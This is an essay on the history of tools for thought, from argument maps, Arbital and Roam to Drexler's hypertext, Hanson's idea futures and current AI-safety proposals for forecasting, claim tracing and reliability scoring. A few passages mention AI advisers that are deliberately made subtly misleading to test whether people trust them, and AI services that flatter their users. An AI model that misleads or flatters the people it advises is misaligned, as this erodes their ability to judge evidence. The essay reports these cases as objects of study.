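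This conclusion rests on the experience of designers and researchers rather than a controlled comparison, so we can't use it to estimate how many users leave because of premature structure. Shipman and Marshall also accepted that every computer system needs some formal structure. Millions of people use spreadsheets, which are so formal that a formula with a misplaced bracket won't work. Perhaps they tolerate this because they usually know they want to add up a column, and they see the total immediately.

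### Argument mapping in the classroom

Classroom evidence suggests that argument maps improve reasoning, so people may abandon them for other reasons. *Improving Analytical Reasoning and Argument Understanding* (Simon Cullen and colleagues, 2018) studied a twelve-week university seminar in which students used software to map the arguments in philosophy papers, with weekly exercises and individual feedback. On logical-reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test, the students improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group. Graders who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also scored the seminar students' essays 0.87 standard deviations higher than essays from a parallel lecture course.

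Both effects are large for a single course. The test questions weren't about philosophy, so the students seem to have learned something more general than how to draw maps of philosophy papers. But students weren't assigned to the seminar at random, and those who chose it may have been keener to improve. The study also can't separate the effect of the maps from that of the practice and feedback. Twelve weeks of careful comments on ordinary written summaries might have produced some of the same gains.

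The seminar also removed most of the reasons for giving up. The students mapped a finished text, so they could take as long as they needed to identify a premise. A teacher corrected their mistakes, and they had a grade to work for. The students who did the work also got the benefit. Someone who maps a live meeting has none of these advantages, which may be why a technique that works well in a course can fail to spread to offices.

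It's also unclear whether people who finish such a course need to keep making maps. If they have learned to notice unstated assumptions, they may do it in their heads from then on. A company that sold mapping software would count them as lost customers, even though the software had done what Engelbart wanted.

### Arbital

In summer 2014, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, suggested to the programmer Alexei Andreev that they build a website for organising knowledge. Andreev looked for earlier attempts and found a "huge graveyard of projects". He turned the idea down, but changed his mind in January 2015 after failing to find a better startup idea. *Arbital postmortem* (Andreev, 2018) describes what happened next.

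The site, Arbital, was meant to solve five problems, roughly in this order: explaining difficult subjects, supporting good debates, notifying people about things that mattered to them, rating what people wrote, and rating the writers. Yudkowsky described the plan in a 55-page document. He and Andreev most wanted to explain AI safety, but they feared that a site only about that, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would never become widely used or respected. So in 2016 they concentrated on mathematics instead.

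Each page on Arbital explained one concept. Its author could list the concepts a reader needed to know first and those the page taught, and the software used these lists to build a sequence of pages for each reader. Someone who wanted to learn Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities, but didn't understand odds could start with the page on odds. Authors therefore had to write explanations that made sense in several sequences, which Andreev found very hard. The team spent a long time adjusting the feature to work with about 30 pages, but needed many more to test it.

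Readers liked the idea and some of the results. Yudkowsky's guide to Bayes' rule was popular, though Andreev couldn't tell whether this was because of Arbital's format or Yudkowsky's writing. At its peak, the site had about a dozen regular contributors, who wrote a few pages a week, and roughly 50 to 200 readers a day. Most readers came through a link from an older guide by Yudkowsky. The company raised $300,000 from about nine investors in August 2016, around the time the team realised that things weren't going well.

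Andreev concluded that everyone wanted to read intuitive explanations of mathematics but "almost nobody would actually spend the time creating them". The team then switched to debate. Bloggers could turn a proposition into a "claim", and readers could record how probable they thought it was or how far they agreed. Andreev had hoped for more support from the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in clear thinking and AI risk. He found that its members also wanted better debates but didn't want to do the work, and he admitted that he didn't either.

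One of the people the team had asked to write about mathematics gave a more specific explanation in reply to Andreev's account. This person happily answered questions for free on Math Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and found it almost too addictive. There, somebody asks a question, gets an answer and says thank you. Writing for Arbital would have meant choosing a topic, guessing what an unknown reader might find confusing, and depending on other people's pages, all for little personal credit.

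Others in the same discussion pointed to Wikipedia as an obvious objection to Andreev's conclusion. Its contributors are often anonymous and get little thanks, yet they have written an enormous encyclopedia. One commenter suggested that it needs only a few people with unusual motives. It can also grow one article at a time, and a reader can benefit from an article on tin without the articles on copper and zinc. By contrast, Arbital's sequences were valuable only once somebody had written every step.

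The post-mortem gives plenty of evidence that Arbital also failed for other reasons. Andreev and his colleagues preferred programming to finding users. Yudkowsky asked for many features that neither he nor anyone else used. Andreev had thought they could start by building for one person, provided that this person used the product heavily and resembled the later users. Yudkowsky didn't use it heavily, and he was a poor model for later users because very few people write explanations on his scale. Matuschak and Nielsen's advice to build a tool for serious work would not have prevented this, because Yudkowsky's work was serious but unusual.

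The two founders also disagreed about testing. Andreev wanted to release something small and learn from its users, while Yudkowsky thought users couldn't give meaningful opinions until they had seen a finished product. The product never got far enough to test Yudkowsky's view, but the team could have found out much earlier whether people would write for it. Another commenter suggested that the team ask people to write explanations before it built any software.

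In early 2017 Andreev burned out, and his two remaining colleagues left after a disagreement about direction. He spent the rest of the year working on a blogging platform for mathematicians, because he believed that "people are willing to do what they are already doing". He contacted more than a hundred maths bloggers, and a good number replied with enthusiasm, but he burned out again before finishing the platform. In January 2018 he was closing the company and handing its software to Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

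### Roam and linked notes

Private notes should avoid the problem with Grudin's scheduler, because nobody else has to contribute and the person who files a note is the one who might use it later. In 2019 an app called Roam Research began to attract people who hoped to think better by linking their notes.

When a Roam user puts a link to "inflation" in a note about wages, the page on inflation automatically shows a link back to that note. Users can collect notes on a subject without first choosing a folder, which avoids some of the premature structure that troubled people with argument maps. Any line of a note can also appear on other pages. Roam displayed these connections as a large web of dots and lines. Appleton, an early user, recalls that Roam was ugly and slow but seemed new, although hypertext researchers had built similar features decades before.

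Many similar apps followed, and several promised better thinking or understanding. Betaworks, a New York investment company, ran a programme for a dozen such businesses, and people made many videos about setting up elaborate note-taking systems. Appleton observed that most of these videos taught a practice, such as keeping a box of linked index cards, and that nobody knew how much the software added to it. She also thought the developers were mostly designing for people like themselves, who research and write for a living.

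By 2024 the excitement had faded. In *‘Tools For Thought’ Failure*, a comment on someone else's post-mortem of Roam, Gwern Branwen argues that this happened because "you do a lot of work for the tools, rather than vice-versa". Users have to enter references, mend broken links, correct spelling and update old notes. They end up with half-formed ideas and lists of papers that most of them will never need. Gwern compares this to keeping itemised grocery receipts from five years ago. He writes that people's lives improve when they finally delete their notes. He thinks the solution is software that does much of the thinking itself.

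Gwern makes an exception for people who write a great deal, such as Niklas Luhmann, a German sociologist who used a box of linked cards. A historian who files thousands of references may use only a small fraction of them, but one could be essential to a book twenty years later. Such writers also reread their notes in the course of ordinary work, and may notice a connection they had forgotten. Gwern suggests only "the 1% of the 1%" need a system like this. That is surely too few, since a doctoral student or a patent lawyer may also return to the same material for years.

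The diagnosis is plausible, but Gwern offers no figures on how many people left Roam or why. Some may have moved to a cheaper or faster app and carried on linking notes. Others may have wanted a hobby and found Roam satisfying as one. Still, a private notebook seems to have its own disparity, because the user does the work now and benefits later, if at all.

### When is a note worth filing?

A simple sum shows why the same app can suit a historian and waste most other people's time. Suppose that it takes 3 minutes to file a note properly, and that finding it again when it's needed saves 20 minutes. If p is the probability that the user will ever need it, filing saves time on average when

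20p > 3, or p > 0.15.

More than 15 per cent of notes must therefore prove useful. If software cuts the filing time to 0.1 minutes (six seconds), the threshold falls to 0.1 ÷ 20 = 0.5 per cent, or one note in 200.

These figures are illustrative, but they add up to a large difference over a year. The table compares two people who each file 1,000 notes, one reusing 5 per cent of them and the other 30 per cent.

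| Share of notes reused | Time saved by reuse | Net result at 3 minutes a note | Net result at 0.1 minutes a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 17 hours | 33 hours lost | 15 hours gained |
| 30 per cent | 100 hours | 50 hours gained | 98 hours gained |

Heavy users do well with either faster or slower software, but occasional users need the faster kind. A note-taking system that works well for the person recommending it may be wrong for most of their audience.

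The same calculation can include Grudin's disparity between who does the work and who benefits. If colleagues get three quarters of the benefit from a shared note, the person who files it saves only 5 minutes per reuse. When filing takes 3 minutes, the chance of reuse needed for that person to break even rises to 60 per cent. At six seconds it is only 2 per cent, so quick filing could make people willing to help their colleagues even if the benefits remain unequal.

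Automatic filing may save less time than it seems to. The software will sometimes put notes in the wrong place, and a user who spends a minute checking each one is back to a threshold of 5.5 per cent. Easy filing also encourages people to save far more, which can make the useful note harder to find. But some notes are worth much more than the time it would take to find the same information again. A note of a forgotten objection to a plan, which nobody would have known to search for, might save a company from a bad decision.

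The calculation also omits what a person learns by filing the note. Buckingham Shum and colleagues argued that people should expect mapping to take effort, because having to state the important distinctions and relationships helps them understand a subject better. If filing a note by hand teaches its author something worth 2 minutes, the threshold falls from 15 to 5 per cent. If the learning is worth more than 3 minutes, filing the note was worthwhile even if the author never looks at it again.

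Automatic filing probably loses most of that benefit. If both methods make a note equally easy to find, filing by hand is better only when the learning is worth more than the 2.9 minutes the software saves, however often the note is reused. A student trying to work out how two theories differ might well learn that much from deciding where a note belongs, but someone filing a receipt almost certainly won't.

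## When did better reasoning tools become a strategy against catastrophe?

Engelbart warned in 1962 that society's problems were outgrowing its ability to solve them, but he did not single out one disaster that better tools had to prevent. Drexler did in 1986, when he argued in *Engines of Creation* that society "must learn to learn faster" before AI and assemblers arrived. Assemblers were hypothetical machines that would build things atom by atom and could copy themselves. He thought humanity might destroy itself if it misjudged these technologies, so better ways of judging technical claims could help it survive. The current agendas rest on much the same reasoning.

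### Fact forums

Drexler complained that societies left life-and-death technical questions to secretive committees, slow journals, quarrels in the media and the technical judgment of politicians. He proposed "fact forums", based on the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's idea of a science court. Experts from opposing sides would present their evidence and cross-examine each other in front of a technical panel. The panel would say what was known and what was still uncertain, and elected officials would decide what to do.

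Drexler used the philosopher Karl Popper's test to separate facts from policy. A statement is factual under this test if an experiment or observation could in principle disprove it. A forum could therefore consider whether a chemical dump causes birth defects, but not whether the residents deserve compensation.

Kantrowitz tried the procedure at Berkeley with a geneticist and a biochemist who had argued publicly about the hazards of Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York State. Graduate students acted as the panel. After several weeks, spent mostly on working out where the two scientists agreed, they and the panel accepted eleven statements of fact. The trial suggests that opponents may agree on more than their public quarrel implies. But both scientists had chosen to take part, and Drexler doesn't report any decision that the trial changed.

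Drexler also described how John Bailar of the National Cancer Institute proposed a science court on the use of X-rays in mass screening, after which his opponents backed down. He concluded that "the mere threat of due process is already saving lives". One episode is weak evidence for that claim, and other pressures may have mattered more.

Drexler had a plausible explanation for why few institutions had adopted the idea. Powerful groups could easily see how open questioning would inconvenience them, while most of the benefit would go to the public. Grudin found a similar disparity two years later in office software.

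### Attaching criticism to its target

Drexler expected any formal forum to be rather slow and to deal with only a fraction of the facts. He hoped hypertext would handle much of the rest. When a journal printed a mistake, the refutation appeared in a separate article that most readers of the original would never see. In the system he wanted, links would work in both directions. An engineer who found an error in a published design could attach a criticism to the exact passage, where all later readers could find it.

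Since anyone could write on the system, Drexler predicted "even greater heaps of utter garbage" alongside the useful knowledge. Readers would set their computers to show only material from publishers or people they respected. Authors would pay a small fee for storage and earn royalties when others read their work. They could also mark their mistakes as retracted.

Drexler thought the most important benefit might be that people could see when an argument had no known holes. On paper, a lack of published objections means little, because brief criticisms are hard to publish and hard to find. If objections were easy to attach, their absence would be more informative. We can put this as a formula:

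P(flaw | no objection seen) = f(1 − d) ÷ [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)]

Here f is the share of proposals with a fatal flaw, and d is the chance that a reader of a flawed proposal sees the objection to it. For simplicity, the formula assumes that nobody raises convincing objections to sound proposals. If half of all proposals are flawed and readers of printed journals see the objection 20 per cent of the time, a reader who has seen no objection should still put the chance of a flaw at 44 per cent. If hypertext raised d to 90 per cent, that chance would fall to 9 per cent.

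But d depends on whether competent critics read the proposal, which links can't guarantee. An obscure page may have no objections because nobody has looked at it. Drexler expected readers to scrutinise important arguments, which is reasonable for a famous claim but less so for a technical detail that few people know is important.

Eric Drexler developed the case for better reasoning tools in a paper, *Hypertext Publishing and the Evolution of Knowledge*. In a review, the reader Tom Breeden mentions acid rain, nuclear winter and genetic engineering as issues that needed discussion across several disciplines, which a hypertext publishing system could make easier.

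Drexler admitted that a large system might not mature before AI and assemblers arrived, so he wanted small systems to have "an effect beyond their size". He hoped that students, writers, researchers and managers would use early versions to refine ideas, which would then spread through ordinary books and broadcasts. Some books had changed society even though fewer than one person in a thousand read them.

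### Xanadu and the Foresight Institute

Drexler's chapter on hypertext credits Bush with the memex and Nelson with hypertext, so he clearly inherited the idea of linked documents from the older tradition. It doesn't mention Engelbart, although his group demonstrated working links in 1968. The design it describes came from Xanadu, Nelson's project for a worldwide electronic library. In *The Curse of Xanadu*, Wolf (1995) called the project a 30-year saga and the longest-running "vaporware" in computing, meaning software that is announced but not delivered.

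Others around Xanadu did know Engelbart's work. Miller (1994), in *The Open Society and Its Media*, argued that hypertext could improve how a society's knowledge evolves. Mark Miller, who had helped design Xanadu, joked that Karl Marx "tied a very large brick to a very large pencil", almost certainly a reference to Engelbart's experiment with a pencil and a brick.

The Foresight Institute brought several of these people together. The institute says Drexler co-founded it when his book came out, to help secure the benefits of new technologies and avoid harm from accidents or misuse. In 1998, Drexler sat on a panel and Nelson gave a talk at a Stanford symposium held thirty years to the day after Engelbart's demonstration, according to the programme in *Engelbart's Unfinished Revolution*. Drexler's appearance there doesn't show that he took anything from Engelbart. Tanya Jones's talk at Engelbart's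 own colloquium two years later, *Foresight web enhancement*, is better evidence. She said the institute had built software to achieve key parts of the hypertext vision of Engelbart, Nelson and Drexler.

The main program, CritLink, let people comment on ordinary web pages. A user put "crit.org" in front of a page's address, and the page appeared with small triangles marking other people's remarks. Colours showed whether each remark was a comment, a query, an expression of support or an objection. One team used CritLink to revise a document on nanotechnology policy until everyone accepted it. But when half a dozen people commented on the same paragraph, the triangles spread across the screen and made it hard to find a particular remark. Jones concluded that the software worked best on single documents.

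CritLink also lacked the feature that mattered most to Drexler's argument, because people who visited a page normally saw no triangles. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Debate with Scientific American* (1996) presents the institute's online dispute with the magazine over a critical article about nanotechnology as an example of the effect Drexler had predicted. The magazine did print four letters about the article, three of them critical. But the institute was a party to the dispute, and magazines printed critical letters long before the web. An unsigned 2006 blog post, *Some links*, says that many people tried software of this kind, and that it succeeded technically but failed socially.

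### Betting on ideas

Robin Hanson, later an economist, came to the subject through the same circle. Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures* (1995) recounts that he left graduate school in 1984 to join people who hoped to change how academia and society develop ideas. He was attracted by their plan for hypertext in which readers could find all the criticism of a published work. By 1988, just as Xanadu was getting funding, he had begun to doubt that anyone had thought the plan through, and he turned to betting markets.

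In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) argued that universities reward researchers for being popular and telling a good story rather than for being right. He proposed "idea futures", in which people would bet on how a scientific controversy would turn out. One of his examples was Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists dismissed until the 1960s. Wegener could have offered to risk $1 to win $4, a bet that makes sense only for someone who gives the theory at least a one-in-five chance of being right. Geologists who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or leave the odds where they were, and anyone could have seen the result.

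Such markets could also pay for research. A foundation would only have to choose the question, and whoever answered it could profit by betting. In another invented example, a foundation that wants to know the mass of a particle spends millions subsidising bets on the answer. A laboratory spends $300,000 measuring it, quietly places bets before publishing, and makes $400,000 when the odds move.

Hanson worked as a visiting researcher at the Foresight Institute. He said his ideas grew out of discussions with friends, most of them connected with Xanadu, and named Drexler and Miller among the most influential. He also cited Drexler's book on hypertext publishing. Hanson's link to Drexler is among the best documented in this history, but the two had different aims. Hanson mainly wanted science to progress faster, although he added that a distorted consensus does more damage as technology changes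 more quickly. The connection to Foresight's concerns became explicit later. The institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associate's Gathering* (2000) describes its members betting on questions related to preparing for future technologies.

Betting markets are a flawed guide to catastrophe because few people would bet on an outcome that would make their winnings worthless, even if they expect it. Hanson noticed this problem with bets that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, and it also applies to bets on human extinction. A market could still help with questions that are settled before a disaster, such as whether a certain safety measure will fail a test next year.

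Hanson designed a play-money game that people could join by email, but he spent too much time on elaborate internal features and neglected the interface. A group in Calgary then built a simpler web version in a few weeks. They announced it in September 1994 and had more than 600 members by April 1995. By 1996, Hanson was applying a similar lesson to hypertext in *Make Finding Web Criticism Easy*. He suggested adding a browser button that would search for pages linking to the current one near words such as "response". The button would miss plenty of criticism, but he thought Xanadu's mistake had been "to work everything out before we get started".

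### Vinge's case for amplification

Drexler and Hanson wanted institutions to judge technology better, which left open what kind of superhuman intelligence, if any, people should try to create. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up that question in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay he presented at a NASA symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this the Singularity and thought competition made it impossible to prevent, but he believed people could still influence its "initial conditions" and so perhaps make it less harmful.

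Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers alone, from large networks, from biology, or from computers linked so closely to people that the users would count as superhuman. He called work on better networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification", and thought it might well succeed sooner than pure AI because the hardest problems of building a mind have already been solved in humans. Adding to a mind should be easier than understanding it completely and building another. He pointed out that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

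Vinge wanted more research on amplifying human intelligence. He suggested, for example, that chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers, and that researchers design programs to use human intuition on problems they normally gave to machines alone. He hoped that amplification would prove safer than AI, since people would take part in the change rather than simply be overtaken by it.

By the end of the essay, Vinge was much less sure. One of his early readers pointed out that amplifying a few individuals could create a sinister elite. Humans also evolved to treat competition as a matter of life and death, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than a greatly enhanced person. He concluded only that amplification deserved consideration and might give people more options.

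This objection is much stronger against some tools than others. An implant that only a few people could afford might give them power over everyone else. A public system for criticising technical claims would help other people check what the powerful say, although those with the most time and money would probably still benefit most.

Vinge cited Drexler's book for the idea that people might confine a superhuman machine and use its results safely. Vinge thought confinement was impractical. The citation shows that he had read Drexler, but not that his case for amplification came from Drexler's case for hypertext.

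### Rationalists and effective altruists

Hanson is a direct personal link to the rationalist community. From 2006 he and Yudkowsky wrote for the same blog, *Overcoming Bias*, and in 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the core of a new website, LessWrong. That year Yudkowsky wrote about "raising the sanity waterline" by teaching people general habits of good reasoning, so that many particular errors would disappear without anyone arguing against each one. He cared about this partly because he found it so hard to discuss the dangers of AI with people who lacked those habits.

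At first the strategy relied mostly on training and used little software. In Engelbart's terms, it improved language, methodology and training, but not artifacts. The Center for Applied Rationality, which began in 2012, taught reasoning techniques at workshops, and in late 2016 it announced that it would focus on helping with AI risk. Arbital was an attempt from the same community to use software, though its first subject was mathematics.

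Matuschak and Nielsen's 2019 essay reached LessWrong soon after its publication. *[Link] Tools for thought (Matuschak & Nielsen)* quotes their explanation of why they had not chosen to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI). They argue that AGI has a fairly specific goal, whereas work on tools for thought explores an open-ended question. They doubt that well-defined goals have produced humanity's greatest breakthroughs, and joke about prehistoric people setting themselves a quarterly quota of irregular verbs.

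The comments were about learning, not about whether such tools could make AGI safer, even though the site is so concerned with AI risk. One person worried that review questions would slow down expert readers. Another wanted economics textbooks to include models of supply and demand that students could adjust, and a third defended books. The discussion was short, so it is weak evidence of what the wider community thought, but it does show that people in this community could admire the essay simply as a contribution to education.

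Grants show the connection more clearly. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which effective altruists set up to pay for work on risks to humanity's future, gave $10,000 to Roam Research and $70,000 each to two forecasting projects. The case for the Roam grant was that linked notes were useful to people already doing research the fund valued. The grant was small, but it is good evidence that a safety-minded funder saw a tool for thought as part of its work. The reasoning was narrower than Drexler's. He wanted a whole society to judge technology better, whereas the fund could justify the grant if Roam made a few dozen researchers more productive.

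### Cyborgism

In February 2023 Nicholas Kees Dupuis and a pseudonymous researcher called Janus took this narrower approach further in *Cyborgism*, an essay on LessWrong. They wanted to speed up alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. They planned to train researchers to think with language models without handing the research over to the models.

The essay starts from the fact that a basic language model continues whatever text it receives. It can produce many different continuations and draw on a wide range of knowledge, but it loses track of long-term aims. People are better at keeping those aims in mind, but they produce fewer alternatives and have less knowledge to draw on. A tool called Loom therefore shows several continuations of the same text as branches of a tree. The researcher picks a promising branch, edits it and asks for more, or goes back to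 an earlier point and tries another direction. A researcher who chooses among four continuations five times in a row has selected one of 4⁵ = 1,024 possible paths.

This looks like Licklider's symbiosis with some of the roles swapped. People still set the goals, but now the computer suggests strange ideas, many of them wrong, and people check them and keep the project on course.

Dupuis and Janus kept people in charge partly for safety. They feared systems that pursue goals by themselves, and an autonomous research assistant would be one, though it was the obvious way to get more help from a language model. AI companies would also learn from it how to build more capable systems. A model could be useful without having any aims if a researcher supplied the direction.

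They recognised that their own tools could have the same effect. An interface that helps someone think about alignment probably also helps someone else build a more powerful model, and many more people are building models than working on alignment. They thought researchers might therefore need to be careful about what they shared. The essay also offered little evidence that the method worked beyond its supporters' experience. People who spend hundreds of hours with a model may well get better at getting ideas from it, but nobody had compared their progress on alignment with that of similar researchers who worked without it.

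### Working to a deadline

Engelbart wanted to help with complex problems of every kind, so a tool that arrived ten years late could still be useful for later problems. Timing matters more when the aim is to prevent one irreversible disaster, because a tool that arrives too late is useless for that purpose.

A deadline favors modest tools that people can use soon, but a slower project can still be the better choice if it would reduce the risk by much more. Suppose one project will certainly be ready in time and reduce the risk by 1 percentage point. Another would reduce it by 10 points but needs fifteen years. If p is the chance that the danger arrives after those fifteen years, the slower project reduces the risk by 10p points on average, so it is better whenever p is above 10 per cent. Someone who is confident that the danger will come within a decade should therefore choose differently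 from someone who isn't sure, even if they agree about how well each tool works.

The deadline also conflicts with Matuschak and Nielsen's advice to explore without a fixed goal. Open-ended work may produce the best tools, but nobody can say when. To meet the deadline, Drexler looked for small systems that would be useful almost immediately, while Dupuis and Janus used existing models.

A deadline also makes the choice of first users more important. Engelbart could start with programmers and let everyone else benefit later, but a safety-minded funder has to ask who will make the important decisions before the danger arrives. Those people may be alignment researchers, officials, AI company executives or voters, and a tool that suits one group may be useless to another.

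Engelbart could treat almost any increase in people's ability to solve problems as a gain, but that is harder to do if some of those people are building the dangerous technology. Drexler expected hypertext to make knowledge evolve faster in engineering as well as in politics. In his section on the dangers of hypertext, he discussed surveillance and censorship, but not the possibility that better criticism would also help engineers build assemblers and AI sooner. For his plan to work, hypertext had to improve society's judgment more than it sped up invention, and he gave no strong reason to expect that it would.

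## What do today's safety-motivated agendas want to build?

In 2024 Finnveden argued that people should try to make AI better at understanding the world relative to its ability to build new technology, the condition Drexler's plan depended on. Others who worry about AI have since published designs for tools that might help, and several resemble designs by Engelbart and Drexler.

### Understanding before building

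Finnveden counts forecasting, policy development, strategy and philosophy as understanding, and coding, robotics, AI research and biological research as building. A programmer can find out in seconds whether a program runs, while someone who predicts the effects of a treaty may wait years and still disagree with others about what happened. Building is also easier to divide into specialised parts that suit precise mathematics. Understanding usually requires drawing on messy evidence from many fields and correcting for political biases.

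If the two kinds of work need different methods, research on one may not help the other much. Finnveden suspects that putting understanding first would be safer, but isn't confident. The two are certainly not fully separate, since a company could also use a system that predicts the results of AI experiments to choose which ones to run.

Finnveden wants better understanding mainly to prevent unforced errors by people in power. This argument is persuasive for dangers that leaders overlook, but less so for a race between two governments that both see the danger and each expect the other to continue anyway.

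Finnveden also thinks that good and bad epistemics both reinforce themselves. A minister who can recognise a reliable forecasting service will probably hire one and use its advice to choose well next time, while one who can't may hire a service that flatters her and then find it even harder to notice the mistake. People may also be more willing to support a new method before they know which side it will favor. Once a party learns that an AI forecaster contradicts its policies, it has a reason to discredit the forecaster. Finnveden considers these arguments plausible but less solid than the case that epistemics matter.

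### What more computing won't solve

Finnveden applies two tests to a proposed project. The first is whether better AI models would soon make the work obsolete. This test comes from the "bitter lesson", AI researchers' name for the repeated discovery that methods using more computing beat methods that rely on human expertise. A team could spend a year writing rules for an AI forecaster, only for the next model to do better without them. The second test is whether companies already have strong reasons to do the work. For example, they will make AI agents better at long tasks even without help from people worried about catastrophe.

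One project that passes both tests is automating the supply of forecasting questions. One AI system would write questions about what tomorrow's newspaper will report, another would answer them, and a third would read the newspaper and mark the answers. More computing power would produce more questions to learn from. Forecasts of events up to a year away would produce fewer results, so researchers would compare ways of reasoning and teach the models those that worked best.

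Forecasts about the distant future have to be used before anyone can check them. Finnveden would therefore use forecasts that look no more than a year ahead to find out which kinds of argument lead people to accurate conclusions. A separate team would make some of the AI advisers subtly misleading. If people accepted terrible forecasts from these advisers, it would be unwise to trust similar advice about the next decade.

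Researchers could also train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it what happened next. This is hard because people update old web pages, which may then reveal later events. Similar experiments on people have to start before the events happen, since researchers can't make a person forget the past few years.

Finnveden worried in 2024 that AI forecasting might not yet be good enough to be very useful. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) for strategic-awareness tools describes current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters. If most of that improvement came from better general-purpose models, that would support Finnveden's warning against putting too much effort into skills that will improve anyway. The experiments on how AI advice affects people would still be necessary.

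Some of Finnveden's proposals are rules and institutions rather than software. For example, independent evaluators could publish how often an AI system misleads people, and a law could forbid companies from paying to make someone else's AI favor them. Finnveden thinks this work is as important as improving the models, although it takes up less of the essay.

### Societal uplift

Douglas (2025), in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, suggests that improving collective reasoning and coordination might deserve higher priority than technical alignment. Like Finnveden, Douglas starts from the claim that almost nobody wants the world to end. If people destroy it anyway, they will have failed at judging evidence, running institutions or solving collective-action problems, in which everyone acts in their own interest and ends up worse off. This argument covers the race between two governments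 better than Finnveden's does.

Douglas thinks there may be a level of competence at which a society could avoid nearly all disasters of its own making. AI increases the danger, but it could also make that level much easier to reach. A sufficiently competent society could wait to build superintelligence until it knew how to do it safely, so it would not have to solve alignment by a deadline. Small teams can start building the tools without anyone's permission, and partial progress is still useful.

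Douglas also lists serious difficulties. Some people would accept a substantial risk of catastrophe to get new medical treatments in time for themselves or their families, and better evidence may not change their minds. Governments may need more power to stop dangerous projects, while citizens need more power to restrain governments. Making institutions serve good values could be hard in much the same ways as aligning AI.

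A commenter objected that someone in 1980 would have expected the internet to improve coordination far more than we would expect today's language models to, yet the internet did not do this very well. Douglas agreed that current models would by default make things both better and worse, but argued that the head of a typical social media company may be content to make a product that harms the world, while the head of a leading AI company is usually somewhat worried about causing extinction. Fewer people also control AI. The distinction is reasonable, but it matters only if a few competing leaders act on their worries, which is itself a collective-action problem.

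Douglas accepted that the plan fails if AI improves very suddenly. The tools that everyone needs might run on 2025-level models, whereas tools for international coordination and oversight of AI laboratories might need stronger models but far fewer users. Another commenter doubted that any level of competence would be enough forever. Douglas agreed, and described the feasible goal as a point after which society can keep solving new problems. This is more believable than the original hope of largely eliminating such risks permanently, but it would require the work to continue indefinitely.

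### Five clusters of tools

Forethought sorts its nineteen sketches into five groups:

- Collective epistemics covers tools that show people what is trustworthy, including provenance tracing and reliability tracking.
- "Angels-on-the-shoulder" are personal assistants that help people make decisions they will still endorse later.
- Tools for strategic awareness would forecast events, explain what governments and companies are up to, and run hundreds of simulations of how a situation might develop.
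- Coordination tools would help groups find common ground. In one proposal, software negotiates for each party and finds a complicated bargain in minutes.
- Assurance and privacy tools would let people check that others are keeping an agreement without seeing their secrets. Two AI companies might use one to verify a limit on training without showing each other their models.

The designs for collective epistemics are the closest to the linked documents of Engelbart and Drexler.

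### Tracing a claim to its source

Suppose an article says that a training scheme raised wages by 12 per cent. In Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) for collective epistemics, software would trace the claim in five steps:

1. Divide the article into single claims, and label each as new or borrowed and as a matter of fact or opinion.
2. Follow the citations back to earlier sources. Where the writer gives none, estimate where the claim probably came from.
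3. Calculate how reliable the claim is from the quality of the sources at each level, allowing for conflicts of interest and for sources that cite each other in a circle.
4. Store the results in a public database, where people can endorse or object to each link.
5. Show the reader a one-screen summary, which she can expand into the full tree of sources.

Six articles about the scheme might all come from the same press release. A reader who sees this knows she has one piece of evidence instead of six.

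Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but warns that errors may accumulate as the software applies a language model repeatedly. If, for illustration, the software identified each link correctly 95 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get a chain of five links entirely right 77 per cent of the time and a chain of ten 60 per cent of the time. It would therefore probably be least reliable on long chains, which are also the hardest for readers to check themselves.

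Another problem is that companies may not reveal how their chatbots arrive at answers. Forethought would treat answers without sources as weak evidence, which might encourage companies to build systems that are easier to check.

Tracing everything would also be expensive. Forethought estimated the cost of a related tool that would mark misleading rhetoric as someone reads. It assumed that a person reads about 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each, and that the software calls a language model five times per sentence, using 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each time. An hour of reading would then use 3 million tokens, which Forethought priced at a minimum of $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. Few people would pay that to read the news, but a publisher could pay once and show the results to everyone.

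### Scoring a speaker's record

Reliability tracking would assess people and organisations instead of single claims. The software would collect their public statements and sort a sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against what happened, and the promises against what the speaker did. Readers would see a rating for each type of statement, with a warning if the record was bad, and could look up how the software had calculated each rating.

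Forethought estimates that one assessment would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, depending on how many statements the software examined and how thoroughly. That is affordable when the person being assessed is a politician with millions of followers.

Deciding what counts as accurate is harder. Forethought would rate a vague statement by averaging over its plausible meanings. On controversial subjects, it would either let readers choose which sources to trust or mark the question as disputed. Letting readers choose might make people more willing to use the tool, but opposing parties could then get opposite ratings for the same politician.

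A rating can also reward people for predicting what everyone already expects. Suppose one pundit makes 20 predictions that everyone considers 95 per cent likely, and 19 come true. Another makes 20 predictions that everyone considers 20 per cent likely, and ten come true. The first pundit is right 95 per cent of the time and the second only 50 per cent, but the second has told people far more that they didn't know.

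Hanson's betting scheme handles this better. At fair odds, the first pundit would break even, while the second would risk $1 to win $4 each time and finish $30 ahead. Forethought noticed the problem and suggests separately tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. But a market's odds already measure how surprising a prediction is when the bet is made, while Forethought's software would have to calculate this afterwards.

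### Making honesty pay

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from people behaving differently when they know others can check what they say. It describes two stable states. In a high-honesty society, most public statements are true, people disapprove of lying, and suspicious claims are often worth investigating, so people are usually better off being honest. In a low-honesty society, lying is so common that liars suffer little for it, so people keep lying.

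A simple model shows what the tools would have to change. Suppose a lie gains a politician 10 units of support, and p is the chance that people find out, in which case the politician loses L units. Lying pays whenever

pL < 10.

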